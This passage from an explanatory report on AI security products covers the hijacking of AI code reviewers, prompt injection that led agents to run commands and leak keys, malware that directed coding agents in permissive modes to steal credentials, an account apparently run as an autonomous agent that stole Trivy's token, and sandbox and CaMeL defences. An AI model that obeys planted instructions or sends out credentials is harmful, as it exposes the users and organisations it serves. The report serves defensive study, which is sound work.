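Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, so he has an interest in showing that the repaired product is safe. The 91.4% figure is more credible because it reflects badly on his company's product. Rynning, who works at Oracle, found and reported the original weakness.

### One key to a million repositories

An attacker can sometimes hijack an AI code reviewer without deceiving its model. CodeRabbit is a widely used AI service that reviews pull requests for other companies. In January 2025, researchers at the Swiss security company Kudelski Security submitted a pull request that made CodeRabbit's servers run code they had written. Amiet (2025) reports in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* that this gave them the service's secrets and tokens, a possible route into its database, and permission to read and change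 about a million repositories (the stores in which projects keep their code), including private ones.

The weakness was in RuboCop, a conventional program that CodeRabbit used to check Ruby code. RuboCop took settings from the pull request it was checking, and those settings could make it run code. While RuboCop was running the code, CodeRabbit's AI reviewed the pull request and correctly warned of a critical security risk. But nothing connected that warning to the server running the code.

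A single private key gave access to all the repositories, according to Conference Intel's *Hack to the Future* (2025), a summary of Kudelski's conference talk. It was reasonable for each customer to let CodeRabbit work on its code, but CodeRabbit should not have kept the key for every customer on a machine that handled code from strangers. The key also gave write access, so an attacker could have added malicious code to a great many products at once. A service that only comments on code does not need write access, though one that also offers to commit repairs does.

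CodeRabbit fixed the flaw within hours and found that nobody had accessed customer data, according to its *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025). The company already had an isolated environment for the programs that check customers' code, but one of them, RuboCop, was running outside it, against company rules. Customers could hardly have discovered this themselves.

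Other products had similar faults. Kudelski examined more than a dozen AI tools for developers and found vulnerabilities in all of them. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how researchers obtained the administrator key for the Amazon cloud account of Qodo, a competing code review service. They could also run code on its production server, from which an attacker could have changed customers' repositories.

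### The claim about 90 organisations

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. In April 2026, a headline on the technology site VentureBeat, *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* (Columbus, 2026), suggested that criminals were already doing the same on a large scale. OODA Loop repeated the headline, but the first sentence of its version refers only to "legitimate AI tools".

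A press release from CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells security software, refers to malicious prompts injected into "GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations". According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, in August 2025. The code looked for AI command-line tools such as Claude and Gemini on the victim's computer and tried to use them to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code.

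The AI tools here were general assistants on developers' computers, and the report does not describe them as security tools. The figure also counts customers that ran the malicious code, and it does not show how often an AI tool carried out the request or the attacker obtained anything. In the Guan and AI Now attacks, an agent read hostile text and then ran commands, whereas with Nx the attacker's code was already running and used the AI tool to help it steal.

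The same report describes one real attempt on a security tool, in which a phishing email carried hidden text meant to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious mail. CrowdStrike adds that such methods have not worked consistently at scale. The report therefore supports the claim that criminals have begun to experiment on AI security tools and have used other AI tools in theft.

### Building a safer reviewer

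The attacks on AI reviewers are similar enough to suggest a safer design. Suppose a stranger proposes a change to a company's open-source project, and the company wants an AI to review it before one of its engineers spends time on it. The design should assume that the stranger can make the AI agent run any program.

The company should start a new virtual machine for each review and destroy it afterwards. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and it is usually harder to escape from than the limits that a coding agent sets on its own commands. A hostile program like AI Now's might still run, but it would find no customer data or developers' files and could not remain for the next review. AI Now objects that programs can break out of confinement, and Claude Code's sandbox had at least two vulnerabilities in 2026. That is a good reason to keep the physical computer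 that runs the virtual machine separate from the release system. But an attacker who hijacked the reviewer would still need a second flaw to escape the virtual machine, which the attacks on Claude Code and Codex did not require.

A separate program should fetch the proposed change and give the agent a read-only copy. If the agent needs to compile the code, it can do so in a temporary folder that nobody uses afterwards. The agent and its tools should take their settings from the company and ignore any in the copy. This rule would have blocked the RuboCop attack and a variation in which AI Now placed its text in files that coding agents treat as standing instructions from the project.

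The virtual machine should hold no secrets, but the agent needs a key to use its model. The key can be kept in a relay, a small program on another machine that receives the agent's requests, adds the key and passes them to the model. The relay should accept requests for that model only and set a spending limit for each review. An attacker could then waste part of one review's budget, but could no longer take the key, as Guan did.

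The relay should also be the only thing on the network that the virtual machine can reach. Otherwise a hostile program could send out whatever it found or download further tools. The relay has to block any feature that lets the model browse the web, since this would reopen a route to the internet. With these limits, the agent cannot look up documentation or download a missing package, and some of the project's tests will fail unless the company has supplied what they need in advance.

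Two programs outside the virtual machine need access to GitHub, one to fetch the code and the other to publish the review. The first should have a credential that only lets it read the one repository, and the second a credential that only lets it post comments there. Both credentials should expire within an hour or so. A third service issues them and keeps the permanent key. Short-lived credentials would not have helped CodeRabbit if the permanent key had stayed on the same server, because an attacker could have used it to create new ones.

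Finally, the agent should not publish anything itself. It should pass its findings to the publishing program in a fixed format, with a file name, line number, weakness type, severity and short explanation. Ordinary code can check that the file and line exist, remove links and reject anything that looks like a credential. The explanation is the weak point, because an attacker can disguise a secret in free text, and Guan got past the scanner that GitHub had built for this purpose. These checks are therefore secondary to the main defence, which is to give the agent no secrets to disclose.

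An attacker can still mislead this reviewer. The stranger's text might cause it to report a dangerous change as harmless, and its output would pass every check because an empty list of findings is valid. The company should not treat a clean review as evidence that the change is safe or let it approve the change, and should keep using its conventional scanners and having its engineer read the change.

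A penetration tester needs a different network rule because it has to reach its target. Allowing it to connect only to the target's address protects everyone else from a mistaken attack, but it does not protect the tester. In Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's experiment, the hostile server was the target, so the stolen settings went to an address that such a rule would allow. It is therefore even more important to run the tester on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. If the test needs a password for the target, it should be one created for the test, and the owner should cancel it when the test ends.

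### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The reviewer above still lets one model read hostile text and choose commands, and it relies on the virtual machine to contain the damage. That approach doesn't work for an agent that sends email or changes a customer's systems, because its purpose is to affect things outside the virtual machine. For such agents, researchers have tried to prevent hostile text from influencing the choice of action.

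The most developed example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request, but never the untrusted data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads the untrusted data and extracts the values the program needs, but has no tools. Conventional software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that record against fixed rules before every action.

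In the code review example, the user asks for a review of a specific pull request. The first model writes a program that fetches the change, has the second model list the weaknesses, and posts the list as a comment. If the stranger's text contains an instruction to collect an API key, the second model cannot carry it out, because it can only return a list. If the list contains an address where the stranger wants the result sent, the program does not use it, because the user's request already fixed the destination. A rule could also allow text derived from a stranger to appear in a comment on that stranger's own pull request, but never to be run as a command. The record attached to each value is a form of the capability that Hardy proposed for his confused compiler.

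Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace messaging. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also exchanged nearly three times as much text with the models, which makes it slower and more expensive. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for a protection that does not depend on the model recognising an attack. However, the guarantee covers only actions and the flow of data, so a misled second model can still return a false list.

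None of those tasks was a code review, so it is unknown how much CaMeL would hinder a security tool. The effect is probably small when the steps are the same each time, as in the example. It would be larger for an agent that investigates a fault, because the agent has to decide what to do next from what it has just read, which CaMeL is designed to restrict.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle. In the simplest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results of those actions. In another, the model commits to a plan before it reads any data, so the data can affect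 the content of a step but cannot add one. They work through ten applications and discuss the loss of usefulness from each design, but do not measure it.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes a coding agent that uses other people's software among its ten case studies. In the safest version, a model without tools reduces the outside code to a bare technical description, with strict limits even on the length of names, and the coding agent sees only that description. The agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. A security reviewer would lose far more, because the dangerous lines are in the code that the description leaves out. Some model has to read those lines in full, and if it also has to run the code to test a suspicion, it can do so inside a disposable machine. The program that publishes the findings from that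 machine then has to keep the untrusted code separate from the rest of the system.

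## Harmful updates from a trusted security vendor: Trivy and CrowdStrike

A disposable machine protects an organisation from the code that its security tool inspects, but the tool is also third-party code, and its maker can change it overnight. In March 2026 attackers used updates to the security scanner Trivy to steal its users' credentials. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, with no attacker involved, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, customers had trusted privileged security software to update itself. Although neither failure lay in an AI model, customers trust AI security products in the same way and often cannot see what an update has changed.

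### How attackers took over Trivy

Trivy is a free, open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. Trend Micro points out in *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* that a scanner needs broad read access to work. That access often covers the configuration files and environment variables where many pipelines keep their credentials.

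The attack exploited a faulty automated check in Trivy's own pipeline, which ran on strangers' pull requests with the project's permissions instead of the strangers'. Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, dates the faulty check to October 2025. On 27 February 2026 somebody used it to steal an access token with wide rights, and on 1 March they deleted most of Trivy's published releases and replaced the real repository with an empty one. The maintainers linked the theft to a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous research agent running Claude Opus 4.5. That description doesn't establish how much a person directed the account, and a human attacker could have exploited the faulty check just as easily.

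Aqua announced the intrusion on 1 March and began to replace its credentials, but this took a few days and it did not cancel all the old ones at once. According to the project's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

On 19 March the attacker used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons that projects use to install and run Trivy on GitHub. Each version of an add-on has a label, and whoever controls the repository can point the label at different code. The attacker redirected 76 of the 77 labels on one add-on and all seven on the other. A company that had used the same version for years therefore received the attacker's code without updating anything. The malicious scanner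 was available for about three hours, and the altered add-ons for about twelve and four hours.

The malicious add-on collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, sent them to the attacker, and then ran the real scan. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that users saw the output they expected. A team that checked only that the scan had finished and its results looked sensible would have found nothing wrong.

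Aqua contained this attack the same evening, but on 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded the affected Trivy images between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its paid product. The company builds that product on a separate system and adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. Users of the free version would have had to arrange a similar delay and review themselves.

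### Revoking every credential together

Suppose an attacker has stolen two of a project's keys, one for publishing releases and one for reading the store where the pipeline keeps its secrets. The maintainers replace the publishing key on Monday and the reading key on Wednesday. On Tuesday the attacker uses the old reading key to copy the new publishing key, and so can still publish releases after both keys have been replaced.

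The safe order is to cancel every credential the attacker might hold, confirm that none of them works, and only then issue replacements. Releases and automated jobs stop until the replacements are in place, so a team under pressure has a reason to replace keys one at a time. The advisory does not make clear whether the Trivy attacker copied new credentials during the replacement or kept an old one that Aqua had missed. Cancelling everything together would have prevented both.

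Users also have to cancel every key that an affected pipeline could reach, because cancelling only those already misused would leave the attacker with the rest. NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the attack, tells users to treat all secrets within the pipeline's reach as exposed.

### An editor extension that recruited AI agents

The February intruder also altered Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code. Robert, citing an analysis by the security company Socket, reports that two malicious versions appeared on the OpenVSX marketplace on 27 and 28 February and that the exposure lasted about 34 hours. The extension tried to start five AI coding agents on the developer's machine, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, in their most permissive modes. It instructed them to look for credentials and other sensitive data and send out what they found. The later version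 instructed them to put the results in a GitHub repository.

Nobody has found a public repository of the kind the extension was meant to create or published the number of installations. The evidence therefore supports only an attempted theft. As with the malicious versions of Nx in August 2025, the attacker's code was already running on the computer and used AI agents. The agents were useful because they could already read the developer's files and use the developer's accounts.

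An organisation can make this harder by turning off the agents' unrestricted modes in central settings, where the product allows it, and by keeping long-lived credentials off developers' machines. It should also treat editor extensions as part of the security product. Otherwise it might carefully review each new version of a scanner but let the scanner's extension update itself on every laptop.

### The European Commission's cloud account

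The European Commission was the most prominent known victim of the March attack. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports that the Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, which supports its public websites. The same day, the attacker searched for more secrets and used the stolen key to create a new key for an existing user.

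The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March. On 25 March it informed CERT-EU and secured the account, cancelling both the stolen key and the attacker's new one. On 28 March ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, released about 91.7 GB of compressed data (340 GB uncompressed). The data relates to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 of them internal to the Commission and at least 29 of them other EU bodies. It includes names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing email, most of them automated notices with little content. The websites stayed online and were not altered.

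CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, based on the timing, the kind of credentials taken and the Commission's use of the compromised version. It is less clear how the data reached ShinyHunters. A different group, TeamPCP, claimed responsibility for the Trivy attack in its own code, and Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether one group passed its access to the other.

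Aqua had removed the malicious code and published guidance by 20 March, five days before the Commission secured its account. Withdrawing a bad release prevents new thefts, but a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. To act on the vendor's warning, a customer has to see it quickly and know which credentials the tool could access. The stolen key also carried management rights over other Commission accounts. CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had used those rights, but a vulnerability scan does not need access to a key that carries them.

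Many other organisations were in the same position. The security company Mandiant said it knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). That figure covers the group's whole campaign, in which it used credentials stolen from one project to get into the next.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

One of those projects was LiteLLM, a program that passes an application's requests to models from many AI companies. An installation often holds keys for several of those companies, which makes it valuable to a thief. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

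In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three features of their pipeline. It used the newest version of Trivy automatically, kept permanent publishing credentials in environment variables, and ran every step in one shared environment. Trivy only had to look for vulnerabilities, but the shared environment let it read the publishing credentials too. Any one of these features might have been tolerable without the others.

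Published estimates of how long the bad versions were available range from 40 minutes to five and a half hours. The best figure is the 2 hours and 32 minutes in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI received the upload and imposed the quarantine. Dholakia and Jaff's "about 40 minutes" cannot be right, because the first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives a similar figure to PyPI's, about three hours. The longest estimate, in Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, runs until PyPI deleted the files at about 16:00 UTC, but PyPI counts the exposure as ending when it quarantined them.

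The longer period is still safer to use when checking for exposure. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tells users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, and a company's own stored copies could have remained available after that.

Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. One automated pipeline may download the same package many times a day, so this is not a count of victims. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took whichever version was newest. In August the security company Hudson Rock examined an archive of data stolen in this attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

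The discovery was partly luck. Trend Micro credits it to a researcher who was testing a plug-in that happened to install LiteLLM. The malicious code had a bug that started more and more processes until computers ran out of memory. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for days.

### What a fixed version protects against

Users who had pinned their software mostly escaped. Pinning means telling an installer to use one particular version instead of looking for a newer one. The strongest form identifies the version by a hash, a long number calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches. A label such as "0.34.2" isn't calculated from the contents, so the Trivy attacker could redirect many of these labels.

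Pinning has to cover everything the pinned component brings in. Before April 2025, Trivy's main add-on called the smaller one by label. A company that had pinned the main add-on by hash before then received a safe copy, but that copy could still fetch the malicious version of the smaller one. LiteLLM's official Docker image did better in March because it also fixed the versions of its dependencies.

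Other signs of safety were less reliable. One label on the main Trivy add-on, 0.35.0, survived the attack. The advisory credits a GitHub feature that locks a release after publication. Aqua gives the same reason in one place, but elsewhere explains that the label already pointed to the code the attacker was building on, so redirecting it could have drawn attention. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the labels that the attacker had redirected. A lock prevents later changes to any release, including a malicious one.

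Digital signatures have a similar limit. They let a user confirm who issued a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe. After March, LiteLLM signed its releases, moved to short-lived publishing credentials, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October 2026, its pipeline still built a malicious version, 1.107.0, gave it a genuine signature and published it, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges.

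The cause was again a credential that nobody had cancelled. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports the company's root-cause analysis. In May somebody put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but the master key stayed active. In October an attacker used it to reach an internal system and took a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. From there the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers.

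Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. IT-Administrator reports that it did this to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and another's to approve it. A two-person rule works only if the system can verify that two people are taking part, and here two stolen tokens were enough to satisfy it. PyPI quarantined the package in under two hours, after about 49,000 downloads.

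### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is endpoint software that monitors a computer for signs of attack. In July 2024, part of it ran in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. Security companies run software in the kernel so that it can monitor what every program does, start before most malware can, and resist attempts to switch it off. But mistakes there are much more serious. If kernel code tries to read memory it should not, Windows stops the whole computer, rather than closing a single program as it would for ordinary software.

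Falcon received two kinds of update. New versions of the program came out fairly slowly, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rules for recognising new attacks came out much faster, sometimes several times a day, and went to every customer at once, including those who had chosen an older version of the program.

In its August 2024 root-cause analysis, CrowdStrike traced the failure to a mismatch between its detection rules and the program that applied them on customers' computers. In February 2024 the company had introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule, including those used in CrowdStrike's tests, accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to check it. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a specific value in field 21.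 When the program looked for the missing value, it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

Two checks could have stopped this. The software that checked new rules before release was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. The program on the customer's computer did not check the length of its list before reading from it, which is a basic precaution.

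CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By then, many computers had crashed, and they crashed again each time they restarted because Falcon loaded the faulty rule before they could download the correction. Technicians had to fix many of them in person. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

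### Changes at CrowdStrike and Microsoft

CrowdStrike wrote the missing length check within a week of the crash and planned to have it on customers' computers by 9 August. It planned to start using its corrected process for checking new rules by 19 August, a month after the crash. The company widened its tests to cover the fields that earlier rules had left open. It also began releasing rules in stages, starting with its own computers and a small group of customers and continuing only if those machines stayed healthy. Customers can now choose how early their computers receive new rules and set different policies for different groups of machines. By July 2025, the company had added a way for Falcon to detect repeated crashes, which had made the recovery so slow, and restart in a reduced mode.

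Microsoft now requires antivirus makers in its partner programme to release updates gradually, monitor the results, and test their incident response plans. It also added a Windows feature called quick machine recovery, which can deliver a repair to a computer that cannot start normally.

The largest change is to move security software out of the kernel. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a Windows platform on which security products can run like ordinary programs, so that a crash would stop the product but leave the computer working. Each vendor still has to rebuild its product and show that it can detect attacks and resist tampering from outside the kernel. A buyer in late 2026 should therefore ask whether the version on offer still loads a kernel driver, and what happens to the computer if the product fails.

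### Choosing between delay and speed

The CrowdStrike failure was obvious within minutes, while Trivy's users saw a normal scan. A remedy that works well in one case may do little in the other.

| Remedy | Malicious update that steals quietly (Trivy) | Faulty update that crashes computers (CrowdStrike) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Strong, if it covers every component | Strong only if it covers detection rules too | Urgent fixes wait until someone changes the pin |
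| Waiting a few days | Strong if others find the problem first | Strong | Known weaknesses stay open for longer |
| Staged release | Weak, since early users see nothing wrong | Strong | The last group waits for new protection |
| Rollback | Prevents new thefts but does not recover stolen keys | Weak once a computer cannot start | An older version has to remain available and safe |
| Less access | Strong, since there is less to steal | Strong if a crash stops only the product | The tool may see less, or need rebuilding |

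Staged release is mainly a defence against the vendor's mistakes. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rule to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An attacker who controls the vendor's release system can skip the stages, and the Trivy attacker redirected dozens of labels at once. A customer's own delay in installing updates is harder to defeat because the attacker doesn't control it.

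PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases and uses three days as its example. That delay would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases in March and the one in October, because PyPI quarantined all of them within three hours. The delay alone would not have protected customers using Trivy's add-ons, because the attacker changed versions that were already years old. Those customers also needed to pin the add-ons to a hash.

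Waiting also relies on other users installing the update first. In March, an ordinary user reported the LiteLLM attack after his computer ran out of memory. If every user had waited three days, he might have discovered it three days later. Security companies that scan new packages as they appear would still find some attacks, so a delay would offer some protection even if everyone adopted it, but less than the record of past attacks suggests.

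The more serious objection is that updates fix weaknesses that attackers already know about, so a customer who waits three days to install a fix is exposed in that time to anyone who has studied it. PyPI therefore advises users to combine the delay with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default. This exception could also be abused. Robert lists a malicious security advisory among the things the Trivy attacker created in February, so an organisation should confirm an urgent fix through a source that the project does not control.

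How long to wait depends on what the update does. A company can usually wait several days to install a new version of a scanner in its build pipeline, because the scanner's list of known vulnerabilities is updated separately. Endpoint software needs new detection rules within hours when an attack is spreading. The company can send those rules immediately to a small group of computers that includes a few of each important type, then to the rest an hour or two later if nothing breaks. It should test the rules this way even though they are only data, because a rule of this kind crashed 8.5 million computers.

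To reverse a harmful update, a customer also needs the last good version, confirmation that it still works with current data, and a way to reach the computers that does not depend on the failed product. EU product-security law will require makers to supply security fixes, but the customer still has to decide how to install them.

### When the vendor changes the model or the prompt

An AI security product can change substantially while its version number stays the same. Its behaviour depends on a language model, the vendor's standing instructions to that model (the prompt), the tools it may call, and the thresholds at which it closes an alert or acts. Much of this usually runs on servers belonging to the vendor or a model company, so the customer never receives a copy to pin by hash. CrowdStrike's customers were in a similar position in 2024, when they could hold back new versions of the program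 but had no control over the rules that guided it.

The change may also produce no error. In a mild example from July 2026, a LiteLLM update changed where the software placed certain instructions in requests to Claude models through Amazon's service. Every request still succeeded and the answers were correct, but the update stopped the service from reusing earlier work. The affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled before LiteLLM released a fix six days later. Those customers could see the problem in their bills. If a new model started to close 5% more of the real attacks as harmless, a SOC might assume that there had been fewer attacks.

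A change of model can matter far more than that. In Shah's *LogJack* tests, one model never ran planted commands and another usually did. A vendor could switch models to save money, or because a model company had retired the old version, without changing anything a customer sees on screen.

A contract should therefore define an update to include changes to the model, the prompt, the tools and the thresholds. The vendor should name the exact model version, record every change with its date, and give notice before a change takes effect. The customer can then run the new version on the same alerts as the old one for a week or two, without letting it close alerts or act on systems, while the old version remains in normal use. Analysts review the cases where the two disagree, and the customer repeats its acceptance tests before switching. Running both versions costs more, and the new version will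 be right in some of the disagreements.

Staged rollouts are worse at catching a fall in detection than at catching crashes. The first group of customers may see only a handful of real attacks in a week, too few to reveal a modest fall, and nobody finds out about a missed attack on the day. At each stage, the vendor can also run recorded attacks with known answers and count how many the updated tool misses.

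Some changes are too urgent for the slower pace. For example, if attackers find a way to make the tool disable accounts, the vendor has to respond the same day. The safest urgent change is one that only limits what the tool can do, such as removing its right to disable accounts or sending a class of alerts to people. If that change is wrong, work slows down and analysts have more of it. A new prompt or model meant to resist the attack may also change the tool's decisions in other ways, so it can follow at the slower pace once the immediate danger has passed.

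Rolling back an AI tool can be harder than rolling back ordinary software, because the old model may no longer be available and the old prompt may not work well with the new one. A vendor that promises rollback should say how long it will keep the old model and prompt running, and the customer should test the rollback once before it is needed. If rollback is impossible, the customer should at least be able to limit the tool to giving advice, while conventional rules continue to raise alerts.

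## What a test must show before an AI security product is trusted

A customer who retests a tool after every update needs a test that would expose a dangerous product, and a high detection score is not enough. In July 2019, for example, the security company Skylight Cyber got known malware past CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry antivirus product that used machine learning to judge files.

BlackBerry Cylance's antivirus engine extracted features from each file, such as the text inside it, and a model turned them into a score. Skylight studied the model and found a strong bias in favour of one video game. Adding certain text to a malicious file changed the score enough for the file to pass, although the program was still malicious. Skylight claims, in its summary in the AI Incident Database, that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a sample of 384.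 Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives a rate of just over 83% for the 384.

BlackBerry (2019) replied that the bypass Skylight had reported was not universal, because it defeated only one component of the product in certain circumstances. Both accounts may be correct. Skylight tested the engine that scores files, and another component might have stopped the same malware on a customer's computer. A buyer should therefore test the whole product as it will be installed.

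Spring, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, dates the patch to 21 July, three days after Skylight published. Panettieri reports in *BlackBerry Cylance Addresses Security Issue* that the company added controls against tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

High accuracy on ordinary samples is weak evidence that a product will stop an attacker who adapts to it. The figure is an average over files mostly written by people who weren't trying to evade that product. An attacker with a copy of the product can try changes to their malware until one evades detection, then apply that change to everything they send, so a product that misses 1% of ordinary malware could miss most of theirs.

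### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even when attackers don't adapt to the product, a good test score can mislead because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record one million events in a day, of which 100 are malicious. A tool catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

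The vendor could truthfully call this tool 99.9% accurate, because it judges that share of events correctly. But a tool that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. Buyers should instead ask what share of attacks the tool catches and what share of its alerts are real attacks. The table holds the detection rate at 99% and varies only the false alarm rate.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
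|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Perfect detection would add only one true alert to any of these rows. The false alarm rate matters far more, and a vendor's test can easily hide its effect by changing the mix of events. Tested on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless events, the same tool raises 990 true alerts and one false one, so 99.9% of its alerts are right.

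If every alert automatically isolated a computer, and each alert came from a different machine, the company would cut off about 1,000 healthy computers in a day to contain 99 infected ones. Checking and reconnecting the healthy ones, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people. An attacker who learned what triggers a false alert could also use the tool to cut off whichever computers they chose.

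Requiring a second sign of attack before isolating a computer greatly reduces the number of healthy computers isolated by mistake. If a second check confirms 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, the tool isolates 94 infected computers and ten healthy ones, and analysts handle the remaining alerts. This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If two models read the same log line, its text might well cause both to make the same mistake.

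### Two benchmarks for SOC work

Public benchmarks can help a buyer judge whether a model has the basic skills. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests models with two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the 609 questions on malware analysis, which have up to ten options each, the model reads a record of what a malicious program did on an isolated test machine, such as the processes it started and the addresses it contacted. In the 588 questions on threat intelligence, which have up to six options each, the model reads page images of published reports on attackers.

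A question may have several correct options, and a model scores only if it selects all of them and nothing else. Models got 23% to 34% of the malware questions right, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. They got 43% to 53% of the threat intelligence questions right, compared with 1.7% for guessing, and scored five to ten points higher when they received the reports as text. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding.

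A score of 34% means an analyst could have used the model's whole answer without correcting it on 34% of the questions. The other answers may still be partly right, because a model that finds three of four correct options scores zero, just like one that finds none.

A more serious gap for a buyer is that every program in the benchmark's malware set is malicious, so the test cannot show how often a model would flag a harmless program as malware. The programs also ran only on an old version of Windows, and the benchmark does not test whether a model can rank incidents or choose a response. Deason and colleagues warn against reading a score as a prediction of accuracy in production, and expect organisations to want test sets built from their own data.

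A published score may cover only half of a benchmark. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives results only for threat intelligence, because the malware records in the other half were too long for the models it tested.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real investigation in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They simulated eight attacks, each modelled on a real one, against a fictional company that Microsoft uses for demonstrations. The agent receives an alert and a related question. It then has up to 25 steps to search 57 tables of logs for the answer, without being told how the tables are laid out. For example, it might have to find the user behind a suspicious sign-in, then use that to identify an account in another table.

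On one benchmark, a correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains evidence from the path to the correct one, starting at 0.4 for the last step before the answer and falling to 0.16 for the step before that. On 589 test questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.293, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606, the highest score. Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on an email fraud and account takeover but only 0.491 on an intrusion directed by a human operator, so the average is a poor guide for a company that mainly fears human-directed intrusions.

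Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when ordinary detection software raises no alerts. Removing the tables of alerts cut GPT-4o's score from 0.260 to 0.213, and giving it only those tables raised the score to 0.459. The increase was so large partly because the researchers built the questions from the alerts. Still, an agent that investigates well from good alerts may do much worse on a new attack that raises none.

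A vendor could inflate its product's score by letting the product retry tasks that the benchmark has marked as failed. In one benchmark, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could review a failed attempt and try again, up to three attempts in all. In a real investigation nobody has the answer in advance, so a buyer should ask for the score on a single attempt.

ExCyTIn-Bench also leaves out false alarms. Every question starts from a real attack, so the agent never has to conclude that nothing happened. The agent also takes no containment action. The newest model in either study is Claude Opus 4.5, older than the Opus 5 that Schneier discussed, so these scores are not the limit of what products can do in late 2026.

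### Finding and repairing flaws

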